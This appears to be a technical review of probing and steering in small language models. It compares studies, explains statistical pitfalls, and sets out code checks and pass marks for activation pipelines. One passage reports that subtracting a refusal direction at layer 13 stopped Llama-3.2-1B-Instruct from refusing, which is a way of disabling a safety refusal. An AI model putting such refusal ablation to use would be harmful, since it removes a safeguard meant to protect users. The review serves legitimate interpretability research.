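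The 93% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Billa's description suggests that the probes separated prompts with the target answer from all the others. If so, always guessing "other" would be 98% accurate for sequences, where only 10 of the 433 prompts had the target answer, and 90% accurate for geography. AUROC would have shown how well the probes separated the two groups.

Billa's refusal test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct provides cleaner evidence. In the first three layers, the refusal direction separated the prompts moderately well, but steering had no effect or a slightly negative one. Separation and steering were both strong from layer 8 onwards, including at the middle layer, where separability was 0.988. Subtracting the direction at layer 13 stopped the model from refusing, while subtracting it at layer 0 left the completions unchanged.

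A low $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ doesn't rule out steering, because later layers can turn an edit into a form that the output matrix can decode. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are mean differences between prompts with worked examples of a task and prompts without them. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer was not decodable with the logit lens at any layer. The reverse happened in only 3. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the answers became decodable at layers 28 to 32. All six models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so how often this happens near one billion is unknown. Still, these results make Billa's rule of rejecting concepts with a peak below 0.05 look too strict for directions that select a task rather than an answer.

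### Steering with probe directions during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The four task families were controlled contrasts in answer format. One tested the contrast alone, and the other three added distracting cues, a competing prior, and interference from a related but wrong pattern, respectively. Xun fixed the thresholds and decision rules before collecting the data used to decide the result.

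Probe AUROC on the development data was at least 0.990 for every model from training step 1,000 of 143,000. Xun then scaled the probe's direction to length 1, added it to the activations, and measured the change in the answer's margin. The margin is the answer's score minus the highest score of any other token.

Almost any edit shifts this margin a little, so Xun repeated each test with random directions of the same length at the same layer. The effect e of the probe direction is then expressed relative to the random ones:

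$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\mathrm{null}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{null}}}$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. If the probe direction raises the margin by 0.010, and random directions raise it by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.006, then z is 1.3. Xun treats values between −2 and 2 as no effect.

By this standard, steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. At the end of training, z was 1.22 for Pythia-410M and 0.97 for Pythia-1B. About two of 48 results would fall outside the band by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence that steering works. Four were negative and came from the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

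For each model, Xun also reports a noise floor, which is the median size of the random effects. It was about 0.006 for both 410M and 1B and rose to 0.033 for 12B, so the test is less sensitive in larger models. At a strength of 1, no probe direction changed the margin by more than 0.016 in any model. If two tokens are the main candidates for the output, a change of that size shifts the probability by at most 0.4 percentage points.

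During training, the activations' component along the probe direction grew eightfold in Pythia-410M and threefold in Pythia-1B, while the effect of steering stayed near zero. Xun concludes that the model's activations represent the variable more and more strongly while its output depends on the variable less and less. The evidence for declining dependence is thin, because Xun divides the steering effect by the size of the component, and this ratio falls whenever the component grows and the effect stays near zero.

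### Why the two results differ

Both studies are preprints by a single author. They differ in almost every part of the test:

| | Billa | Xun |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Difference between class means | Weights of a logistic regression |
| Length of the edit | Length of the difference, 2 to 149 in ten examples on Gemma-2-2B | 1, multiplied by a range of strengths |
| Layer | All layers, keeping the largest effect | One layer, selected beforehand |
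| Tasks | One-word completions about meaning or facts | Contrasts built from templates |
| Effect | Change in the target's probability | Change in the answer's margin |
| Comparison with random directions | None reported | Same length and layer |

The choice of direction matters because a probe can use activation entries that have no effect on the output. Suppose one entry is y + n, where y is the concept and n is unrelated noise, and another is n/5. Subtracting five times the second entry from the first gives y exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −5). Most of the probe's length comes from the second weight, which only cancels noise. If the output depends only on the first entry, an edit of length 1 along the probe direction therefore has about 20% of the effect of one along the mean difference, (1, 0).

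Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that best decode a concept also best steer the output in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from a probe that corrects for noise to the plain mean difference, at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the best probe steered truthfulness only 21% to 64% as well as the mean difference, and steered sentiment about equally well.

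A truth probe on Gemma-2-9B shows a similar mixture. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the probe's highest-weighted features were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked highly only in the probe changed 6%.

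This still doesn't fully explain Xun's result. If the effect is proportional to the edit, and g is the direction that raises the margin fastest, a random direction of length 1 has an effect with a standard deviation of $\lVert g \rVert/\sqrt d$. For a probe direction w, this gives

$$z \approx \sqrt{d}\,\cos(g,w)$$

At Pythia-1B's width of 2,048, a cosine of 0.2 would produce a z of about 9. Xun's z of 0.97 implies a cosine of about 0.02, so Xun's probe directions were almost perpendicular to anything that affected the answer, a much bigger mismatch than Sadeghi and Becker found.

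The length of the edit doesn't explain the result either, as long as effects are proportional to length. Longer edits would then increase the effects of the tested and random directions by the same factor, so z would not change. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at all tested strengths but does not list them. If they were all small, the test could have missed an effect that appears only with a large edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes how weak steering fails to change behaviour and strong steering degrades the model.

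The tasks are a more likely cause. At step 1,000, Pythia has seen about 2 billion tokens and knows few facts, so an AUROC of 0.990 suggests that the probe detects something visible in the template. An untrained model might score almost as high, but Xun's first checkpoint is step 1,000. The output of Pythia-1B also tracked the label poorly, with an AUROC of 0.71 for the answer's margin even at the end of training. Steering can hardly strengthen a link that the model barely makes. In Pythia-2.8B, though, the margin reached 0.968 and steering still failed, so the direction or layer must matter too. (Xun used an intact copy of this model after finding corrupted weights, which the next section covers.)

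Billa's reported effects are probably somewhat inflated. Billa keeps the largest effect over all layers, which favours positive values, and doesn't compare it with random directions to show how large the best layer's effect would be by chance. Some numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. For example, the increase from steering towards "she" on Gemma-2-2B is 0.012 in the text but 0.151 in a table.

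In both studies, a high probe score didn't predict a steering effect. Neither study tested both kinds of direction on Pythia with the same prompts, so they don't show whether mean differences would have worked on Xun's tasks. Xun's replication on two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern, but it counted only as "weak" under the rules set beforehand. Small Pythia models can respond to edits along a mean difference, as Pythia-1.4B did in Tigges and colleagues' sentiment test.

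### Telling a steering failure from a bug

Steering code can be checked without a concept that steers well. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the code passed two such checks. Adding a direction with zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly, and the effect on the output grew with the strength. However, none of the seven methods for choosing a direction improved the answers.

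Steering a concept that other people have already steered in the same model is a stronger test of the steering code. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried 29 ways of steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama away from a kind of reasoning error that a probe could partly detect. None improved accuracy, but the same code did change refusals, so a general fault in the code is unlikely to explain the failure. For models near one billion parameters, Billa's refusal test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the "Paris" test on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct could serve as similar checks.

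The test also needs enough prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29% to 43% of examples moved in the wrong direction even when the average effect was positive, so five prompts could easily mislead. Some failures depend on the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and many showed no improvement.

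### Screening concepts on a small model

Billa also asked whether measurements on a small model can predict which concepts will steer a larger one. Peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ on Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the steering effect on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 with the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The second result is more surprising because Qwen and Llama models come from different companies.

Much of this correlation could come from concepts that don't work in either model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10 of the 23 families have a peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ above 0.1 and 13 do not. Suppose those 10 also have the 10 largest steering effects on the bigger model, but the order within each group is random. The expected rank correlation is then

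$$\frac{13\,(7-12)^2 + 10\,(18.5-12)^2}{1012} = 0.74$$

where 7 and 18.5 are the average ranks of the two groups, 12 is the overall average, and 1,012 is the total squared deviation of the ranks 1 to 23. A screen that could only tell "some effect" from "no effect" would therefore already reach 0.74.

Billa acknowledges this floor effect and recalculates the correlations within each model using only families above 0.1. The correlations drop to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B but stay at 0.84 to 0.93 on the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. Each uses only 9 to 14 families. Billa does not report this recalculation for the cross-model test, so the evidence supports using a small model to pick out promising concepts but not to rank them.

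Rejecting a concept because it fails on the small model is riskier. Nine families pass the 0.1 threshold on Pythia-6.9B and only six on Pythia-410M, so a screen on the smaller model would miss at least three. Billa didn't test screening with a model below 1.5 billion parameters, and the weaker link between $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and steering in the smallest Pythia models suggests screening would work less well with models that small.

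## Model family, training data and faulty checkpoints

Billa's screen carried over from a small Qwen model to a Llama model, but two small models of similar size can give different results. Pythia-410M and Qwen3-0.6B both have a width of 1,024 and roughly half a billion parameters. They differ most in how much text they were trained on.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
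| GPT-2 medium | about 10 billion per pass | about 28 per pass |
| Pythia-410M | 300 billion | about 730 |
| Pythia-1B | 300 billion | about 300 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18 trillion | about 37,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | about 60,000 |

GPT-2 probably made several passes over its data, but even ten would come to only 100 billion tokens.

Extra training text should help most with facts about the world. Suppose a country and its capital appear together once in every billion tokens. If the models' training texts were similar, the pair would appear 10 times per pass through GPT-2's text, 300 times for Pythia and 18,000 times for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Merullo and colleagues' threshold for OLMo-1B was about 4,000 co-occurrences, so only the Qwen model would pass it. French needs far less text, since Sarkar and Deka's narrow student models separated it after about 0.5 billion tokens, though they learned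 from a teacher model.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates did much worse on Pythia than on Llama-2, which trained on about 2 trillion tokens. They suspected that the amount of data was the cause but could not confirm it, because the two families also differ in their mix of text, tokenizers and architectural details. Probing Pythia-1B after 75, 150 and 300 billion tokens would partly test this explanation. If R² were still rising steeply at the end, more text would probably have helped. However, the learning rate falls during training, so a checkpoint at 150 billion tokens differs from a model that finished training there.

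Probe accuracy can change even when a model's architecture and size stay fixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed four versions of OLMo-2-7B for pairs stated in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and then levelled off. They also probed a model during reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each step fell only to 0.792.

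Batch size is another cause of variation unrelated to model size. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that batch size affects the effective rank of the output matrix (roughly the number of directions it uses) but hardly changes the effective rank of the last token's final-layer activations. Batch size is therefore more likely to disturb output-aligned measures such as Billa's $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ than to disturb a trained probe.

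The other cause is the random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the PolyPythias, which add nine new seeds to the original run at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. If AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.01 across the ten 410M runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. A gap of 0.02 between Pythia-410M and Qwen3-0.6B would then be weak evidence that the model family matters.

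Size still has some effect, especially in the smallest models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 23 models from five families through their Jacobians. Similarity between the late layers of models from different families, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.052 when both models are ten times larger. Most of that increase occurs below roughly one billion parameters. But Gemma-3 scores lower than every other family at every size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) finds parameter count a weak predictor of how tree-like the distances between a prompt's activations are, and recommends reporting it together with the model family, the kind of text and the layer.

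### Layers of small models settle later

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, asked how early in training each layer starts to behave as it does at the end. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all from the series that learned from a deduplicated version of the Pile. They ran the last training batch through checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 and recorded what each attention and feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. They then compared these outputs with those of the final checkpoint:

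$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A_c^{T}A_C\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_c^{T}A_c\rVert_F\,\lVert A_C^{T}A_C\rVert_F}$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_C$ are the centred outputs at checkpoint c and at the end, with one row per token. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is 1 if the two sets of outputs differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

After 20% of training, the 2.8B model's average CKA with its final state was about 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. Nearly all layers of the 2.8B model resembled their final state by then, while most layers of the 160M model remained different from theirs for most of training and approached it less steadily. Early layers converged first at every size, so the late layers of a small model are the last to converge.

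Diehl Martinez and colleagues link this to the effective rank of the matrices that write to the stream. In small models, the late layers' matrices tend to use a shrinking share of their dimensions as training continues. The attention layers with a high effective rank were the ones that settled early. This match was perfect in the 70M model, but that model has only six layers. They note that the link is a correlation and that they tested only Pythia.

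Anyone who repeats the measurement on a laptop should use many more tokens than the model has dimensions. For two unrelated sets of n random activations of width d, the expected CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 tokens, this is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.72 at Pythia-2.8B's width of 2,560, so the wider model would appear to have settled earlier even if neither model had settled. With a million tokens, the bias is negligible.

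A probe can decode a concept from a layer that is still changing. Xun's probes reached an AUROC of 0.990 by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. But a direction from one checkpoint may not work on another, so each checkpoint needs its own probe. Interpolating between checkpoints is also risky. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the geometry of activations in OLMo and Pythia passes through three phases rather than changing steadily in one direction.

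### Late layers at widths up to 1,024

Xu's 2026 preprint, *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, reports a threshold between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. It introduces a measure called Subspace PGA, which tests whether the distances between a layer's activations align better with the directions the output matrix reads than with random subspaces of equal size. The result is a z-score relative to the random subspaces.

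Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The z-score peaked at 9 to 24 in intermediate layers. During training, models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment in their late layers, even as their predictions improved, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it.

No Pythia model has a width between those two values, so the exact threshold is unknown. GPT-2 large, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B all have widths in that range. Width also rises with parameter count across Pythia, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

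The loss of alignment doesn't necessarily make a linear probe less accurate. Xu traces the loss to a few dominant directions that move away from those the output matrix uses, and removing these dominant directions restores the alignment. Logistic regression, unlike a mass-mean probe, can give such directions a small weight.

Xu later revised the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and the new abstract no longer includes the claim about size. The revision examines the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. Changing the final activation along these directions moves the token scores less than a random change of the same length does, but changes the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between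 the scores of "cup" and "glass" can reverse which word is more probable.

Xu concludes that comparing activations by distance can miss differences that matter for prediction. The same objection could apply to Subspace PGA, which compares distances, so the threshold is only a tentative reason to avoid the last layers of a narrow model. A wide model's last layer can also be a poor choice, because binding probes on Pythia-1.4B did much worse there than at the best layer.

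### Large entries, first tokens and the final normalisation

A small model's activations can vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. Li and Subramani found one principal component with at least 90% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 small. If the other 767 directions share the remaining variance equally, the standard deviation along that component is at least 83 times that along any other. Khan and colleagues found a component with 99.74% of the variance in Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which the same calculation gives a ratio of almost 600.

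Suppose such a direction has a standard deviation of S within each class and is unrelated to the concept, while every other direction has a standard deviation of 1. With n examples per class, the mass-mean probe's weight on it is wrong by about $S\sqrt{2/n}$. That weight then multiplies values that themselves vary by S. Leaving out the errors in all other directions, the separation becomes

$$\Delta \approx \frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2S^4/n}}$$

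where D is the distance between the true class means. For D = 2 and n = 100, accuracy is 0.84 when S is 1, 0.69 when S is 5 and 0.51 when S is 20. Collecting more data is a slow remedy, because n has to grow with the fourth power of S. Reaching an accuracy of 0.80 would take about 760 examples per class at S = 5 and about 190,000 at S = 20.

Logistic regression and Marks and Tegmark's covariance adjustment both reduce the problem. Removing the leading principal components, as Khan and colleagues did, is another remedy, but the components should be computed from neutral texts. In the film reviews that Tigges and colleagues used, the first component was the sentiment direction, so removing it would have removed the concept.

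A large constant entry in the activations does not affect a mass-mean probe, because it cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other, but it does distort cosines. For example, if one entry is 100 in every activation of width 896, and the other entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.92.

A first token with large activations can still distort a probe's results when a pipeline averages over texts of different lengths. Suppose one of the token's entries is always 1,000, and the texts are 20 to 30 tokens long. The first token then contributes between 33 and 50 to the average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Accuracy fell to 0.69 in this case, as described above. If the positive texts also tend to be shorter, the probe can instead score well by detecting length. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids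 both problems.

The final normalisation divides the last layer's activation by its overall scale and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Xu notes that Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, while Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which does not. In the example with a width of 896, an entry of 100 makes the divisor about 3.5, and an entry of 50 makes it about 1.9. The same sentiment signal would therefore be 1.8 times as strong in the text with the entry of 50, which adds to the spread of a mass-mean score within each class. Some software libraries return the last layer's activations after this normalisation but all other layers' activations without it. A sudden change in activation length at the last layer may therefore reflect this convention, and directions found before and after normalisation are not directly comparable.

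### Duplicate weights in Pythia-2.8B

Xun computed a hash of the weights in every checkpoint before using it. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so two checkpoints with the same hash almost certainly contain the same weights. For Pythia-2.8B, Xun found checkpoints with different labels but identical weights. Comparing file sizes or loading the checkpoints would not have revealed the fault, because all checkpoints of a model have the same size and the duplicates load normally.

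The fault is in the current upload of the standard model, which was supposed to be trained on the full Pile. Xun cites a report, filed with EleutherAI on 6 March 2026, that the files are identical from step 0 to step 6,300. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the upper limit could be 6,000, or 63,000 if a digit is missing. Xun also cites an audit from February 2026 that traced five generations of copies and found the original release intact.

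According to Xun, the faulty files also match those of the deduplicated model at the same steps. If that is literally true, the deduplicated model's early checkpoints would be duplicates too, but Xun doesn't report this. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used the deduplicated model's checkpoints, so it is worth hashing them before repeating the comparison.

The reported duplicates are early checkpoints, so the final weights of the standard 2.8B model should be usable for testing code. However, these weights may be a copy of the deduplicated 2.8B model's. If so, the standard 1.4B and 2.8B models differ in training data as well as size, and comparing the standard and deduplicated 2.8B models would show no effect of deduplication because they are the same model.

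Studies of how a concept develops during training need the most care, because a series of identical checkpoints gives a flat curve, which could wrongly suggest that the model has not yet begun to learn the concept. For the Pythia models they tested, Ravulapalli and Chadha counted only checkpoints with distinct weights, including 10 for Pythia-410M, 14 for 1B and 7 for 1.4B.

Older Pythia results can also be hard to match to a current model because EleutherAI renamed the models. *Basic facts about language models during training* reports that those once called 350M, 800M and 1.3B are now 410M, 1B and 1.4B. It also reports that learning-rate schedules in the early suite were inconsistent between sizes, though the Pythia team thought this unlikely to affect its findings. A researcher who can't reproduce an old score should check which release it came from as well as the model's name.

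## Setting pass marks before moving an extraction pipeline to a larger model

A pass mark is the lowest control score that a researcher will accept as a sign that the code works. The researcher should set it before the run, because afterwards they can blame almost any disappointing score on the model's size, family or checkpoint.

The table gives the scores that correct code should reach on small models. The first column of scores covers models with 0.4 to 0.8 billion parameters, and the second covers 1 to 1.7 billion. "Unknown" means the named study lists no score for models in that size range.

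| Concept | Measure | 0.4–0.8B | 1–1.7B | Source | Does a failure suggest a code fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | Accuracy | 0.99 | unknown | Sarkar and Deka | Yes |
| Legal or medical text | Accuracy | 0.97–0.98 | unknown | Sarkar and Deka | Yes |
| Inflection | Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.94–0.95 | Li and Subramani | Yes |
| Sentiment | AUROC | 0.96–0.97 | unknown | Khan and colleagues | Yes |
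| Harmful requests | AUROC | 0.96–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | Llorente-Saguer | Yes |
| Difficulty of AMC problems | Rank correlation | 0.84 | 0.83–0.85 | Lugoloobi and Russell | Yes |
| Seven emotions | AUROC | 0.88 | unknown | Khan and colleagues | Probably |
| Coordinates of 45 cities | R² | 0.53–0.67 | 0.60–0.66 | Wu and colleagues | Only if R² is near zero |
| Coordinates of world places | R² | unknown | unknown | Gurnee and Tegmark | Only if R² is near zero |
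| Year of death | R² | unknown | unknown | Gurnee and Tegmark | Not on its own |
| Grammaticality (BLiMP) | AUROC | unknown | 0.73–0.74 | Wang and colleagues | Only if AUROC is near 0.5 |
| Pairs stated in the prompt | Accuracy | 0.17 or lower | 0.65–0.71 | Ravulapalli and Chadha | Not at 410M, possibly from 1B |
| Truth | AUROC | unknown | 0.59 | *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* | No |

Results from neighbouring model sizes can help estimate some of the unknown cells. A student model with 18 million parameters separated French with 98.9% accuracy, so a failure at 1.3 billion would suggest a bug in the code. Sentiment scores in Qwen2.5 differ by only about 0.01 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Scores for truth and bindings can't be interpolated because they jump between one size and the next.

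These scores are targets only for the setup that produced them. The emotion score, for example, depends on Khan and colleagues having removed the leading components.

### Why an easy control misses many faults

Controls such as French or inflection are good first tests because correct code almost always passes them. But broken code often passes too, because both concepts can be decoded at almost every layer. For example, code that saved layer 3 instead of layer 12 would score about the same.

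A pipeline that silently failed to load the trained weights could still beat chance on sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a sentiment probe that reached nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation on a BERT model with random weights, using token-averaged activations from 300 film review sentences. The paper recommends comparing every result with that of a randomised network, so the pass mark for an easy control should be above the randomised network's accuracy as well as above chance.

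Differences in how the code combines tokens are also harder to detect on easy concepts. Agarwal reports that every pooling rule scored above 0.90 on the six easiest of PoolBench's 17 concepts. That is very unlikely for the rule that averaged 0.50 over all 17, but it may well be true of most rules. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity and film-review sentiment, the best rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than using the last token. Code that used the last token by mistake could therefore pass on academic tone but score clearly lower than expected on toxicity.

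PoolBench itself contains a fault of this kind. One of its 19 rules should have selected tokens by their grammatical role, but the parser matched nothing, so the rule fell back to averaging all tokens on every passage in all three models. Its scores looked reasonable, and the only sign of the fault was that they were identical to those of plain averaging. Comparing the outputs of settings that ought to differ takes a few seconds and can expose such a fault.

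### Matching controls to faults

Each common fault needs a control that it would actually disturb.

| Fault | Control | Result with correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | Sentence pairs that are identical up to one word | Same activations before that word, different ones at it |
| Wrong layer | Place coordinates, probed at every layer | R² rises until about mid-depth |
| Wrong last layer | Output matrix applied to the last saved activation | The model's own token scores |
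| Labels attached to the wrong texts | A hash of the prompt, stored with each activation | Every hash matches the label file |
| Probe scored on its own training rows | All labels shuffled before the split | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Wrong or duplicate weights | Hash of each weight file | Matches the release and differs between checkpoints |
| Error in computing directions | A known direction planted in the activations | The same direction, up to rounding |

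**Token position.** In "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", a probe should be at chance on "dogs" and above chance on the verb. It will succeed on "dogs" if the code saves activations one token too late, and fail on the verb if the code saves them one token too early. The researcher can also compare the two activations at "dogs" directly, since they should agree up to rounding. Running a few sentences both alone and in a batch would show whether the padding added to shorter sentences has shifted the positions.

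Position errors can also depend on the tokenizer. Mistral's tokenizer splits a digit into two tokens, a space marker and the digit, while "France" and "Thursday" are single tokens. Billa's code looked up the first token of each answer, so on arithmetic prompts it checked for the space marker instead of the digit. After Billa corrected this, Mistral answered 64.5% of the arithmetic prompts correctly. Printing the chosen token as text would reveal the mistake.

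The rise in place and date scores over the first half of the layers can reveal layer-indexing errors such as a reversed order or code that saves the same layer every time. The curve is too smooth to reveal a shift by one layer. On Pythia-410M the rise may also be small, since the spelling of a name alone gives an R² of about 0.61 for world places. Logit lens accuracy changes more sharply between layers. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, Billa found that it was zero up to layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 13, on prompts whose answer was London or Paris.

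The logit lens is an exact test at the last layer, where it repeats the model's own final calculation, so the saved activation must give the model's own token scores. Billa's published numbers fail this test. On Gemma-2-2B's arithmetic prompts, the last layer scores 0.573 although the model answers 65.7% correctly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B's geography prompts, the last layer scores 0.002, and a trained correction raises this to 0.576. Billa attributes the drop on Qwen to a mismatch between the final normalisation and the layer, and suggests that Gemma's last layer represents information differently. Neither explanation fits well, because the logit lens and the model should apply the same calculation to this layer. More likely, the software library had already normalised this activation and the code normalised it again. The earlier layers, on which Billa's main results depend, would not have this problem.

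**Labels.** If a share q of the labels is wrong at random and the classes are balanced, a probe whose direction is still good has a measured AUROC of

$$\mathrm{AUROC}' = 0.5 + (1-2q)(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sentiment score of 0.96 falls to 0.87, which a strict pass mark would catch. But if the file lists 500 positive texts and then 500 negative ones, a bug that shifts the labels by one row changes only one or two of them, and the score barely moves. The same bug would reverse nearly every label in an alternating list. A stored index can catch both cases. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) describes an index that gives each activation's row number, question identifier, label, token count and prompt hash.

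Shuffling the labels tests for a different fault, which is overlap between the probe's training and test rows. With overlap, the probe can memorise even random labels and score well on them. The shuffle has to come before the split, so that both parts carry the same random labels. Shuffling within groups, for example among prompts of equal length, can only pair a prompt with itself if it is alone in its group. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports thirteen such groups and bases its main interpretation on a stricter shuffle without self-pairs. The study also rebuilt its 396-row evaluation set from scratch and obtained the same hash, which guards against unnoticed changes in the data.

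**Weights and repeatability.** A file hash is the direct test for wrong weights, as the duplicate Pythia-2.8B checkpoints showed, but it doesn't test whether two runs of the code agree. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) checked extraction, patching (replacing activations during a forward pass) and determinism (getting the same result twice from the same input) separately for each model before any experiment. Xun banned the programming language's built-in hash function and derived random seeds from MD5 digests. In Python, the built-in hash of a text changes between runs by default, so seeds made from it would change too. When a cloud machine restarted after 174 of 192 units of work, Xun's run resumed with identical results.

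**Arithmetic.** To plant a direction, the researcher copies n saved activations, adds $a v$ to every copy, where v is a random vector of length 1, and labels the copies positive. The class means then differ by exactly $a v$, and a mass-mean probe must return it. A more realistic version puts different texts in the two classes. If the noise is equal in every direction, with standard deviation s, the cosine between the planted and recovered directions should be about

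$$\cos = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + 2ds^2/n}}$$

For a width of 896, 1,000 texts per class and a = 3s, this is 0.91. A few very large directions in real activations would lower it, so the exact version is the better test of the code.

Planting the direction during the forward pass also tests the steering code. If the code adds $a v$ after layer 10 at the sixth token, the saved activation there should change by $a v$, and everything at earlier layers or earlier tokens should stay the same. This test is best run in 32-bit precision. Between 256 and 512, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only even integers, so adding 0.5 to an entry of 300 has no effect.

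### From a failed control to the chance of a fault

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed control should worry a researcher. Let p be the chance of a fault before the test, f the chance that a fault makes the control fail, and c the chance that sound code passes. After a failure, the chance of a fault is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose p is 0.3 and f is 0.9 for every control. A sentiment test that sound code passes 98% of the time then gives

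$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.02} = 0.95$$

Even with sound code, a one-billion-parameter model might pass a truth test only half the time. Failing the test would then raise the probability of a fault in the pipeline from 0.3 to 0.44. If the pipeline has already passed the sentiment test, the probability of a fault is 0.04 before the truth test and 0.07 after failing it, so the model is a much more likely cause of the failure.

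This last step assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the code has a fault, but often they aren't. A wrong layer index may ruin the truth test and leave the sentiment test unaffected. Suppose the 0.3 consists of 0.1 for layer faults, which the sentiment test never detects, and 0.2 for faults that both tests detect 90% of the time. Passing sentiment and failing truth then leaves a 0.24 chance of a fault, more than three times the figure obtained by assuming independence. Most of that chance comes from layer faults, so a layer control is a more sensible next step than another easy concept.

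The exact tests avoid the problem because sound code always passes them. It returns the planted direction and reproduces the model's output from the last layer, to within rounding error. So c is 1, and any larger discrepancy means there is a fault, regardless of p. Running these tests first leaves fewer faults for the probe-based controls to detect.

### Choosing the pass mark and the number of examples

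A pass mark has to lie above what a probe reaches by chance and below what sound code reaches on a bad day. With n test examples per class, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about $0.41/\sqrt{n}$. Let A be the expected AUROC and $\sigma_A/\sqrt{n}$ its standard error. A mark can satisfy both conditions only if

$$n \ge \left(\frac{0.41\,z_0 + \sigma_A z_1}{A - 0.5}\right)^2$$

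where $z_0$ sets how rarely chance may pass and $z_1$ how rarely sound code may fail. The table uses $z_0 = 3.34$, which keeps the best of 24 independent layers below the mark 99% of the time, and $z_1 = 2.05$, which lets sound code pass 98% of the time.

| Concept | Expected AUROC | σ | Test examples per class | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.96 | 0.14 | 13 | 0.88 |
| Grammaticality | 0.73 | 0.35 | 83 | 0.65 |
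| Truth | 0.59 | 0.40 | about 590 | 0.56 |

These numbers are minimums because they account only for chance variation in the test sample, and using a different training sample adds more variation. For an easy concept, a larger test set also allows a much stricter mark. With 100 sentiment examples per class, any mark from 0.64 to 0.93 would meet both conditions. The better choice is 0.93, because a pipeline that had mislabelled a quarter of the texts would pass at 0.64.

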